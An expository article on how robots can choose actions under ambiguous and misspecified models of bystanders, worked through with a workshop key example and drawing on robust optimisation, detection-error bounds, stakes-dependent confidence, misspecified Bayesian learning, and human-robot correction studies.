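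The workshop has no such favourable trade-off. Across the four models, the variance of the score is 15.8 for keeping the key, 10.2 for the hook and 3.0 for the office. Moving from the hook to the office removes 70% of the variance but also 24% of the average score. An investor can shift a thousandth of a portfolio, but the robot has to choose one of three separate options. The method is therefore better suited to continuous choices, such as how much room a robot leaves when passing someone, than to discrete ones, such as where it puts a key.

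Gotoh and colleagues also describe a "satisficing" approach, in which the designer sets the lowest acceptable score and uses the largest set that still guarantees it. The best guaranteed scores for the four workshop sets are 10, 9, 6 and 2. With a target of 8, the robot plans against {A, B} and uses the hook, while with a target of 5 it plans against {A, B, C} and returns the key. Any target above 2 rules out the full set, which is useful because the guarantee drops sharply there and the set no longer distinguishes between the actions. The designer still has to decide how much a finished job is worth when it may leave someone worse off, but that is easier to discuss than a confidence level.

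### Models that a test could not tell apart

Economists who worry about errors in their models set the radius another way. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent ask whether data could distinguish the worst-case model from the baseline, the model the agent would otherwise trust. They choose a strength for the adversary, find the worst case for the decision at hand, and calculate how often a statistical test would confuse the two models. They then adjust the strength until this error rate, called the detection-error probability, is acceptable.

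Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, fix the radius before looking at any particular decision. The designer chooses three numbers:

- the chance of rejecting the baseline when it is true, usually 5%
- the chance of accepting the baseline when the alternative is true, usually 20%
- the horizon T, which is how long the designer expects the situation to stay the same

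The alternatives add a push to a quantity that otherwise moves at random around its expected course. A steady push of k, measured in units of the noise in one period, moves the test result by k√T standard deviations after T periods. For a 5% test, the result must be 1.64 standard deviations above its expected value before the tester rejects the baseline. Catching the alternative 80% of the time takes another 0.84. The test therefore has at most an 80% chance of catching any push up to

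k = (1.64 + 0.84)/√T = 2.48/√T,

and the set contains all of them. Balter and Pelsser prove that the same limit works for pushes that change over time and depend on what has happened so far, provided that none ever exceeds k. Letting the push change freely brings the extra caution of a rectangular set.

For the worker who hangs the key on the hook about half the time, the noise in one shift is 0.5, so the radius is roughly 1.24/√T, where T is the number of future shifts. If the designer expects the worker's habits to last for 25 shifts, the robot should plan for rates between about 25% and 75%. For 100 shifts, the range is about 38% to 62%. Balter and Pelsser deliberately don't use past records to set T, because the designer has already used them to estimate the baseline.

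The argument for this method is that the agent has to cope with any alternative model that might go undetected for the whole horizon. But a model that a test would detect after 100 shifts can still cause harm on the first night. If the robot must decide tonight and can't undo the result, the relevant horizon is the evidence it will have before it acts. There may be none, in which case the formula puts no limit on the radius. The radius also ignores losses, so it is the same whether mugs or medicine are at stake.

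### Protection that fades

All of these methods give full protection inside the set and none outside it. *A Soft Robust Model for Optimization Under Ambiguity* instead lets the level of protection vary smoothly across the set. In an investment example using 25 years of market data, this gave a higher average return than standard robustness in every case tried, with a relatively minor loss of protection against bad outcomes.

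One way to apply the idea to the workshop is to give each model an allowance, which the robot adds to its score under that model before looking for the lowest score. The allowance is zero for the likeliest model and grows as a model becomes less plausible:

allowance = g × ln(highest weight / this model's weight).

With g = 3, the allowances are 0 for A, 1.5 for B, 3.6 for C and 6.9 for D. The lowest adjusted scores are 3.5 for keeping the key, 4.6 for the hook and 4.9 for the office. The robot returns the key, even though the set still includes the supervisor. A failure that would harm the supervisor no longer cancels out one that would harm the more likely workers.

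The designer now has to choose g instead of a boundary. At g = 0 every model gets full protection, and at very high values only model A counts. The robot keeps the key if g is below 1.4, uses the hook up to 2.7, returns the key up to 4.2, uses the hook again up to 13.7, and keeps the key beyond that. Softening the boundary has removed the sudden collapse caused by model D, but neither raising nor lowering g makes the robot steadily more considerate.

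In *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, Tsang and Shehadeh (2024) use a simpler mixture. The agent gives weight 1 − θ to the average score under its best estimate and θ to the worst case. Under fairly general conditions, raising θ from 0 to 1 produces a series of sets, each containing the one before. They recommend the mixture partly because the worst distribution in a standard set often puts all its probability on a few extreme outcomes, so it is unlikely to describe the world accurately. For the workshop's four models, the robot uses the hook if θ is below 0.5 and keeps the key if it is above. It never returns the key, because the worst case over all four models still contains the conflict.

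### Letting the stakes decide

Someone may accept a friend's guess about when a shop closes but want better evidence about which mushrooms are safe to eat. In 1982, the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin built a decision rule on a related idea. The agent grades probability distributions by how reliable the evidence for them is, drops those below a chosen grade, and picks the action with the highest minimum expected score over the rest. The chosen grade reflects how much risk the agent is willing to take.

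*Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) makes the size of the set depend on what is at stake. The agent holds a series of nested sets of probability distributions, which Hill calls a confidence ranking. If a statement is true for every distribution in a small set but not for every distribution in a larger one, the agent believes it with little confidence. A cautiousness coefficient assigns a set to each level of stakes, with larger sets for higher stakes. In the version Hill works out in full, the stakes of an action are its worst possible consequence.

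Hill illustrates this with an urn of a million balls. A governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. One bet pays $10,000 if a ball drawn from the urn is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. If the advisers are right, the bet is worth at least about $9,990 on average. Given only what the governor knows for certain, it could be worth as little as −$100. A second bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand, so a red ball would lose $1 billion. It seems reasonable to take the first bet on the advisers' word and refuse the second. A worst-case rule with one fixed set can't make both choices, because multiplying every outcome by the same number never changes what it chooses.

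Hill also notes that irreversible consequences raise the stakes. We can test this with the workshop key. In the first version, everyone who fails loses 8, as before, which might represent a morning's delay. In the second, the cupboard holds an emergency inhaler, so a worker who can't find the key loses 800, while the supervisor's loss stays at 8. In the third, the cupboard also holds poison, so the supervisor's loss is 800 too. Each cell gives the robot's choice and its average score over the original weights.

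| Uncertainty set | Delay | Inhaler | Inhaler and poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | hook, 7.4 | hook, −111.4 | hook, −151 |
| {A, B, C} | return, 5.6 | return, 5.6 | return, −34 |
| {A, B, C, D} | keep, 6.4 | return, 5.6 | keep, −350 |

Suppose the robot uses {A, B} when the worst outcome is a delay and all four models when that outcome is irreversible. In the first two versions, it does at least as well as it would with any fixed set. It avoids a pointless trip when only a delay is possible, and when a life may be at stake it protects the worker who looks only in the office.

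In the third version, the same policy gives the worst result in the column. Every action now risks a loss of 800 under some model, so the robot keeps the key to help with its next job. Higher stakes justify a wider set only while some action remains safe under all the added models. If no action is safe under all of them, the designer needs to add one, such as the office drawer, which scores 5 in all three versions.

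The robot must also work out the stakes from every model the designer can think of, including those it then leaves out of the set. If it considered only {A, B} in the inhaler version, the hook would seem to carry no risk.

### Is there a common scale?

A stakes-dependent rule needs a way to convert possible losses into confidence levels. For example, it has to specify whether a possible loss of 800 calls for 99% or 99.99% confidence. Losses and confidence levels have different units, and nobody has supplied a conversion between them. Without one, a critic can say that the rule only moves the arbitrary choice from the size of the set to the conversion.

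Hill's theory requires less than this objection suggests, because the agent only has to rank its beliefs by confidence, not say how much more confident it is in one than in another. Experts already provide such rankings. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports with high confidence that a standard measure of warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, and with only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C.

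Hill regards the conversion as a matter of taste, like an investor's aversion to risk. Two people with the same evidence and the same ranking may stop relying on a belief at different stakes without either making a mistake. Hill proves that once the scale for outcomes is fixed, a person's choices determine both the ranking and the conversion, provided the choices satisfy certain conditions. In policy, scientists would report what they believe at each level of confidence, and the policy maker would choose the level to act on.

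This is a good answer for a person who bears the consequences of their own caution. It is weaker for a robot, because a designer chooses its preferences and its mistakes affect bystanders. A worker with asthma may want a much stricter conversion than the company that bought the robot. So even when the conversion is a legitimate value judgement, the wrong person may be making it.

Expected loss offers a common scale. If the supervisor's loss stays at 8, returning the key scores higher on average than using the hook once a worker who can't find the key would lose more than 20, since 0.15 × 20 equals the 3 points of task value the robot gives up by returning it. The designer could add model C to the set at that point. But this threshold depends on C's weight of 0.15. If C's true probability were 0.03, the threshold would be 100. A designer who trusts the weights enough to set the threshold this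 way could simply use the average. Otherwise, the designer has to rely on Hill's judgement of taste.

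## When the true bystander is outside the set

Most of the methods so far assume that some model in the set is right or nearly right. Eventually the robot will meet a bystander who matches none of the models, which is called misspecification. How much this matters depends on how much that bystander loses from the action the robot chooses.

### Missing models that do no harm

Suppose the designer's set omits a worker who can borrow a colleague's key after some delay. This worker loses 5 if the robot keeps the key, 3 if it uses the hook, and nothing if it returns the key to the office. Model C, the worker who looks only in the office, loses 8, 8 and 0 from the same actions, which is at least as much in every case. Any score the robot can guarantee with C is therefore also guaranteed with the omitted worker. Adding this worker to the set would change nothing, for the same reason that adding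 "nobody comes" changed nothing.

The guarantee for the chosen action holds as long as the loss from that action under at least one listed model is as large as the real person's loss. This can be a different model for each action. So the designer doesn't have to imagine everyone who might come, and only needs to ask who would be worst off for each place the robot might leave the key.

A valid guarantee may still do little for the bystander. For every action, the larger of the losses under models B and D is 8, so a guarantee based on both models holds for anyone who can lose at most 8. With the set {A, B, D}, the robot keeps the key because every action has the same largest loss. The guaranteed score of 2 is correct, but the unlisted worker still loses 5.

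### A cleaner nobody listed

Now suppose the set is {A, B, C}, so the robot returns the key to the office with a guaranteed score of 6. That evening a cleaner needs the cupboard. The office is locked by then, and the cleaner can find the key only if it is on the hook. The cleaner loses 8 if the robot keeps the key or returns it to the office, and 0 if the robot hangs it on the hook.

No model in the set loses anything when the key is in the office, so the set doesn't account for the cleaner's loss. The robot scores −2, but with the smaller set {A, B} it would have used the hook and scored 9. The designer added C to protect one more worker, but the resulting extra trip to the office locks the cleaner out.

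### Why more data can make matters worse

Watching people may make such mistakes worse instead of correcting them. In the hall with two doors, suppose that blocking the left door saves the robot work worth 3 and harms a person who wanted to use it that day by 8. The robot has two models of a regular visitor. One gives a 90% chance of going left each day, and the other gives 20%. The visitor actually goes left half the time.

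Before it observes anything, the robot plans for an expected loss of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and leaves the door clear. The true expected loss is 4. The 90% model is wrong, but it still protects the visitor because it overestimates the loss.

Then the robot watches for 20 days and sees ten exits to the left and ten to the right. The 20% model makes this record more likely by a factor of

(0.2 × 0.8)¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 315.

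If the two models started with equal weight, the 20% model now has 99.7% of it. Even a 99% credible region therefore excludes the other model, whose inclusion had protected the visitor. The robot expects a loss of only 1.6 and blocks the door, and the visitor loses 4 a day on average.

The long-run result depends on relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is 0.511 from the true behaviour to the 90% model and 0.223 to the 20% model. The difference, 0.288, is the average daily increase in the log odds favouring the 20% model. After 20 days this comes to 5.75, or odds of 315 to 1. Individual records vary a lot around this average, and the 90% model still has about a 25% chance of being ahead after 20 days, falling to about 1% after 200. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, if the true theory is missing, the posterior moves to whichever listed theories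 have the smallest relative entropy from it. Relative entropy measures how well a model predicts behaviour and ignores what people lose, so the nearest model can be the one that most understates the harm.

Starting with many priors doesn't prevent this. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, study a decision-maker who holds a set of priors and updates each one by Bayes' rule. They prove that if one model on a finite list is closest to the truth, and every prior gives every model some weight, all the priors converge on that model. In one example, the decision-maker believes that an urn contains either one-third or two-thirds white balls, but the true share is three-fifths. Every prior converges on two-thirds. If someone secretly swaps the urns so that the draws repeat the sequence white, white, red, the decision-maker still becomes sure of the two-thirds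 model and never notices the pattern.

A credal set can therefore shrink to a wrong point, so its narrowness is not evidence that it is right. If the true share is one-half, neither model is closer to the truth, and different priors keep giving different answers however long the record is. They can also differ forever on outcomes that never occur. Marinacci and Massari suspect that exact ties are rare in simple problems, but they doubt that real problems are that simple, since researchers still can't tell which model of stock returns is best after decades of data.

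*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what statisticians do about this. More data gradually removes the influence of a bad prior but generally does not fix a bad model. The width of the credible region also no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, so a 95% region need not contain even the best-fitting value 95% of the time.

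One common remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power w below 1, which widens the posterior. With w = 0.1, the odds after 20 days at the doors are only 1.8 to 1, and both models stay in the set. But the odds reach 315 to 1 after 200 days, so a fixed w slows convergence without changing the final beliefs. According to Jewson, a single w also can't generally give the right amount of uncertainty about several quantities at once.

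Other remedies replace the likelihood with a measure that is less sensitive to rare surprises. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to a worker's actual behavior on each of 19 days, but one in a million on the twentieth. Its likelihood over the 20 days is about one seventh that of a model that assigns 0.5 every day. The alternative measures reduce the effect of that one day, but under misspecification they can favor a different wrong model, and someone still has to choose which measure to use.

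A small error in the models isn't always safe either. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes an agent who may blame bad results on herself or on her circumstances. It shows that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which explanations her long-run beliefs concentrate on, even though the best-fitting parameters stay the same.

### When the agent's choices decide what it sees

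The visitor at the doors behaved the same way whatever the robot did. When a robot chooses where to hide a key, its choices also determine which of its mistakes it can discover. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses an agent with two actions and two models that uses Thompson sampling. Before each action, the agent draws one model at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true.

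Their setting can be adapted to the workshop. In one model, workers have an 80% chance of finding a key on the hook and a 30% chance of finding one in the office. The other model reverses these figures. The table shows the results for three sets of true chances, none of which matches either model.

| True chance, hook | True chance, office | Better supported when the robot uses the hook | Better supported when it uses the office | Long-run belief |
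|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | hook model | hook model | hook model |
| 70% | 90% | hook model | office model | either one, by luck |
| 40% | 50% | office model | hook model | never settles |

In the second row, acting on each model produces evidence for that model. If the early evidence happens to favour the hook model, the robot will end up using the hook almost every time, although 20% more of the workers would find the key in the office. In the third row, acting on each model produces evidence against it, so the robot keeps switching. In both cases the total shortfall can grow in proportion to time, whereas the average shortfall shrinks to zero for an agent that settles on a model recommending the best action.

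Dai and colleagues prove their results for rewards with normally distributed noise, and report that the same broad pattern holds for other rules based on the posterior. With more models and some symmetry in the errors, endless switching is harder to sustain, and beliefs are more likely to settle on one model or a few. A long list of models is therefore less of a safeguard than it may seem. These problems arise even if workers never change their habits. If they also respond to the robot, as people did when it drove past them, old evidence becomes even less reliable.

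### Guarantees that no longer hold

The guarantee that a plausibility threshold keeps the true model requires α to be below δ times that model's prior weight. A missing model has a prior weight of zero, so no positive α is small enough. Bengio and colleagues' limits on the probability of harm and Cohen and Hutter's protection against events that nobody listed fail for the same reason. The intersection method for several imperfect demonstrators assumes that the true reward function lies inside every declared bound.

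Conformal prediction keeps its coverage as long as new visits resemble the recorded ones. Hoeffding balls need no prior or list, but they assume that the same probabilities produced every recorded transition.

### Testing whether any model fits

A posterior compares the models on the list with each other, so it cannot show that all of them are bad. At the doors, the 20% model ended with 99.7% of the weight. But if that model were true, the chance of ten or more exits to the left in 20 days would be about 0.26%. An ordinary significance test at the 1% level rejects both the 20% model and the 90% model.

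Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, study agents that plan against a list of "types", each a complete account of how another agent behaves. In their simplest example of a bad list, the other agent alternates left, right, left, right. One listed type always goes right, and a second repeats left, right, right. Each type predicts the agent's move correctly about half the time.

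A bad list doesn't always stop the agent from succeeding. Suppose the task is to make the same choice as the other agent once. Both types correctly predict "right" on the second move, so the agent finishes by then. Now suppose the only type on the list goes right, left, right, left. The agent always expects to succeed on the next move, but it always picks the opposite of what the other agent does. Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical" if it can trap the agent in a loop like this.

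They compare the agent with an ideal one that knows everyone's true type, and prove a series of guarantees for lists that are not critical:

- The agent has some chance of finishing whenever the ideal agent does, if every action it chooses really could lead to success.
- It is certain to finish whenever the ideal agent is, if it only ever moves to states that the ideal agent might also move to.
- It has the same probability of finishing, if it only chooses actions that the ideal agent might choose and neither agent prefers faster routes.

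A fourth result shows that the agent is as likely as the ideal one to finish by any given deadline if their states can be grouped so that both move between groups with the same probabilities. Researchers call this grouping a probabilistic bisimulation, and software can check for it.

These results concern the agent's own task, so a robot could meet every condition and still lock the cleaner out. But the third condition suggests a way to check a bystander set. A designer can imagine people who are not in the set, work out what the robot would do if it knew about each of them, and see whether it already does that. The check only covers people the designer thinks of.

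For use during the interaction, Albrecht and colleagues developed a running test of a single type, or of the agent's whole weighted list treated as one type:

1. After each real action, use the type to generate imaginary actions for the same moment, building up many imaginary records alongside the real one.
2. Give each record a score for how well it fits the type. One score compares the probability of each action taken with that of the likeliest action.
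3. Fit a curve to the differences between the imaginary scores. The curve can be lopsided, because the differences often are early on.
4. Reject the type if the real record lies so far out that the curve's height there is less than 1% of its peak.

They first tried this on agents that chose actions at random, from probabilities that changed at every step. In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct type and half with a wrong one, the test was often correct at close to 100% of steps, even with 20 possible actions. But a score based only on how often each action occurred performed very poorly on wrong types, because all these random agents look alike when averaged over time.

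The results were mixed for agents that adapted to what the other did. The test usually accepted correct types but often failed to reject wrong ones, because a wrong type may differ from the true one only in situations that the testing agent's own choices never bring about. When the testing agent acted at random, accuracy improved greatly for opponents built as decision trees but stayed fairly low for opponents built as neural networks. Likewise, a robot that always uses the hook will never find out who cannot reach the office. It could try other places, but each trial might leave somebody without the key. A workshop is also unlikely to supply anything like 10,000 observations of one person.

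### How rational would the person have to be?

In the noisy-choice model, apparent carelessness is another sign of misfit. If the robot's list of goals is missing the one a person has, the person's behaviour will look careless under every goal on the list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this to decide how much a robot should learn when someone pushes its arm. The robot estimates the rationality parameter λ along with the goal. If even the best-fitting goal requires a low λ, the robot learns little from the push.

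Their estimate for a single push is

λ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u is the push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions a push can have. Suppose a robot knows only about height above the table and pushes have two dimensions. Someone who pushes down with a force of 2 and sideways with a force of 1 gives λ = 2/(2 × 1) = 1. Someone who pushes down with 2 and sideways with 10 gives λ = 2/(2 × 100) = 0.01. The second person has wasted nearly all their effort if height is what they care about, so they probably care about something else. A robot that fixed λ in advance would learn the same lesson about height from both.

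Bobu and colleagues first ran an offline test in which 12 people each corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. The estimates of λ were significantly higher when the robot's list of features included the one the person was correcting. In a second study, 12 people taught the arm through four tasks. When the correction concerned a feature missing from the list, the new method left the arm significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a method with fixed λ. When the feature was on the list, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

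*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot kept a joint distribution over λ and the weights the person placed on efficiency, closeness to the table, and distance from a laptop. The researchers fixed the total size of the weights so that the robot could separate them from λ. If λ is zero, every goal explains a demonstration equally well, so the robot keeps its prior beliefs.

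Twelve people guided the robot arm holding a cup of coffee. When they tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct goal with a high λ. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their bodies, which was not on the robot's list of goals, λ was low for every goal. But when the person started in a different position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that those people were protecting the laptop. In another task, people lowered the cup towards the table gradually, but the robot's formula for "close to the table" favoured dropping it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked careless even though the goal was on the list, and only the pooled evidence of all 12 made the goal clear.

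Bobu and colleagues regard the laptop mistake as part of a wider problem. The more goals a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit any given behaviour, so a robot with a long list of goals needs plenty of varied evidence before it can tell that the true goal is missing. They also point out that a low λ can mean either that the list is incomplete or that the goal is on the list but the noisy-choice model describes the person badly. The worker who never looks at hooks would seem careless even under the right goal. A designer who responded by adding more goals would be fixing the wrong part of the model, which can lead to a confident mistake, as it can in reward inference from biased people.

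Learning less is also not enough to protect anyone. If a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to them, the push produces a low λ, and the robot correctly concludes nothing about the table. But it keeps moving too close to the person.

### Responding to a poor fit

A robot that finds its models fit badly has to change what it does. Suppose the workshop robot, planning with {A, B, C}, learns that somebody unexpected has been using the cupboard. Besides its three usual actions, it can wait at the entrance and offer the key to anyone who comes in. Waiting delays its next job, so the task value is 4, but no listed worker loses anything. The table gives each action's lowest score for three sets.

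| Uncertainty set | Keep | Hook | Return | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | return |
| {A, B, C, cleaner} | 2 | 1 | −2 | 4 | wait |
| {A, B, C, someone who always loses 8} | 2 | 1 | −2 | −4 | keep |

**Widening the set** works in the second row, but only because waiting is available. Without it, adding the cleaner would make the robot keep the key, which harms everyone who needs it. The designer also has to think of the right addition. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) shows that an agent can keep a wrong model forever even while comparing it with rivals. This can happen if the wrong model produces evidence that supports it, the agent starts out fairly committed to it, and there aren't too many rivals at once.

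**A catch-all model** represents everyone the designer failed to imagine. It should describe a person who loses less from actions that keep people's options open. A person who loses the maximum whatever the robot does is useless under the worst-case rule because, as the third row shows, every action then gets the same worst-case score, which hides the differences between actions. If the modelled person lost nothing when the robot waited, the robot would wait.

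A catch-all can also be scored on its predictions alongside the other models. At the two doors, the designer could add a third model in which the visitor goes left at a fixed but unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely at first. Suppose this model gets a prior weight of only 1% and the original two split the rest. After the same 20 days it has about 32% of the posterior weight, so a 95% credible region includes it. Its estimate of the rate is now 50%, which puts the expected loss from blocking the door at 4, so the robot leaves the door clear. Albrecht and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, a method that learns the other agent's behaviour from scratch. Such a model needs enough observations, and somebody still has to specify what the person loses.

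Decision theorists have a more general version. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) lets the agent consider every possible model but penalises those outside the list according to their distance from it. Each action's score is

the minimum, over all models p, of the expected score under p + κ × the distance from p to the nearest listed model.

When κ is large, the agent mostly trusts its list. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the outside models as a "protective belt" and separates fear that the whole list is wrong from caution about which listed model is best. Suppose only the 20% model remains at the doors and the distance is relative entropy. With κ = 10 the robot still blocks the left door, but with κ below about 4.7 it leaves the door clear.

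*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) also uses a margin, ε, to keep a decision-maker from still underestimating a risk as data accumulate. In the doors example, a margin measured in relative entropy would have to be at least 0.22 to reach the true rate from the 20% model. A designer who doesn't know the true rate can't calculate that figure, so choosing κ and ε remains a matter of judgement.

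In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), the agent adjusts this caution itself. Its concern fades while a model explains past observations well and grows when it doesn't. Depending on how quickly unexplained evidence raises its concern, the agent may end up averaging over its models, planning for the worst, or doing something in between. Its behaviour can also cycle. For example, a robot that starts waiting at the entrance may see no more failures, regain trust in its old models and go back to leaving the key in the locked office.

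**Taking a reversible action** doesn't require the robot to guess who is missing. In the workshop, waiting scores 2 points less than returning the key if only the listed people come, and 6 points more if the cleaner comes. Waiting therefore scores higher on average if the chance of the cleaner coming is above one in four. But the robot cannot wait forever, and some tasks have no reversible option.

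**Asking a person** can lose fewer points. Suppose a question takes one point off the robot's score, and a manager replies that only the cleaner is coming tonight. The robot can then use the hook and score 8. Bobu and colleagues suggest stopping to ask when λ is low for every goal. Recent systems try to ask more useful questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies which features of a task a person's demonstrations have left unclear and asks for feedback on those. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose pairs of movements for the person to compare, so that the person doesn't have to work out what the robot has misunderstood. These comparisons help most when the robot already represents the right features but lacks evidence about them. To learn about a locked office it has never considered, the robot would probably need to ask an open question and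 have a way to turn the answer into a new model.

Questions also take up people's time, and the person who answers may not know about the cleaner or share the cleaner's interests. If the robot tests its models separately on 50 visitors a day and each test has a 1% chance of rejecting a correct model, false alarms will make it stop to ask about once every two days even if every model is correct.
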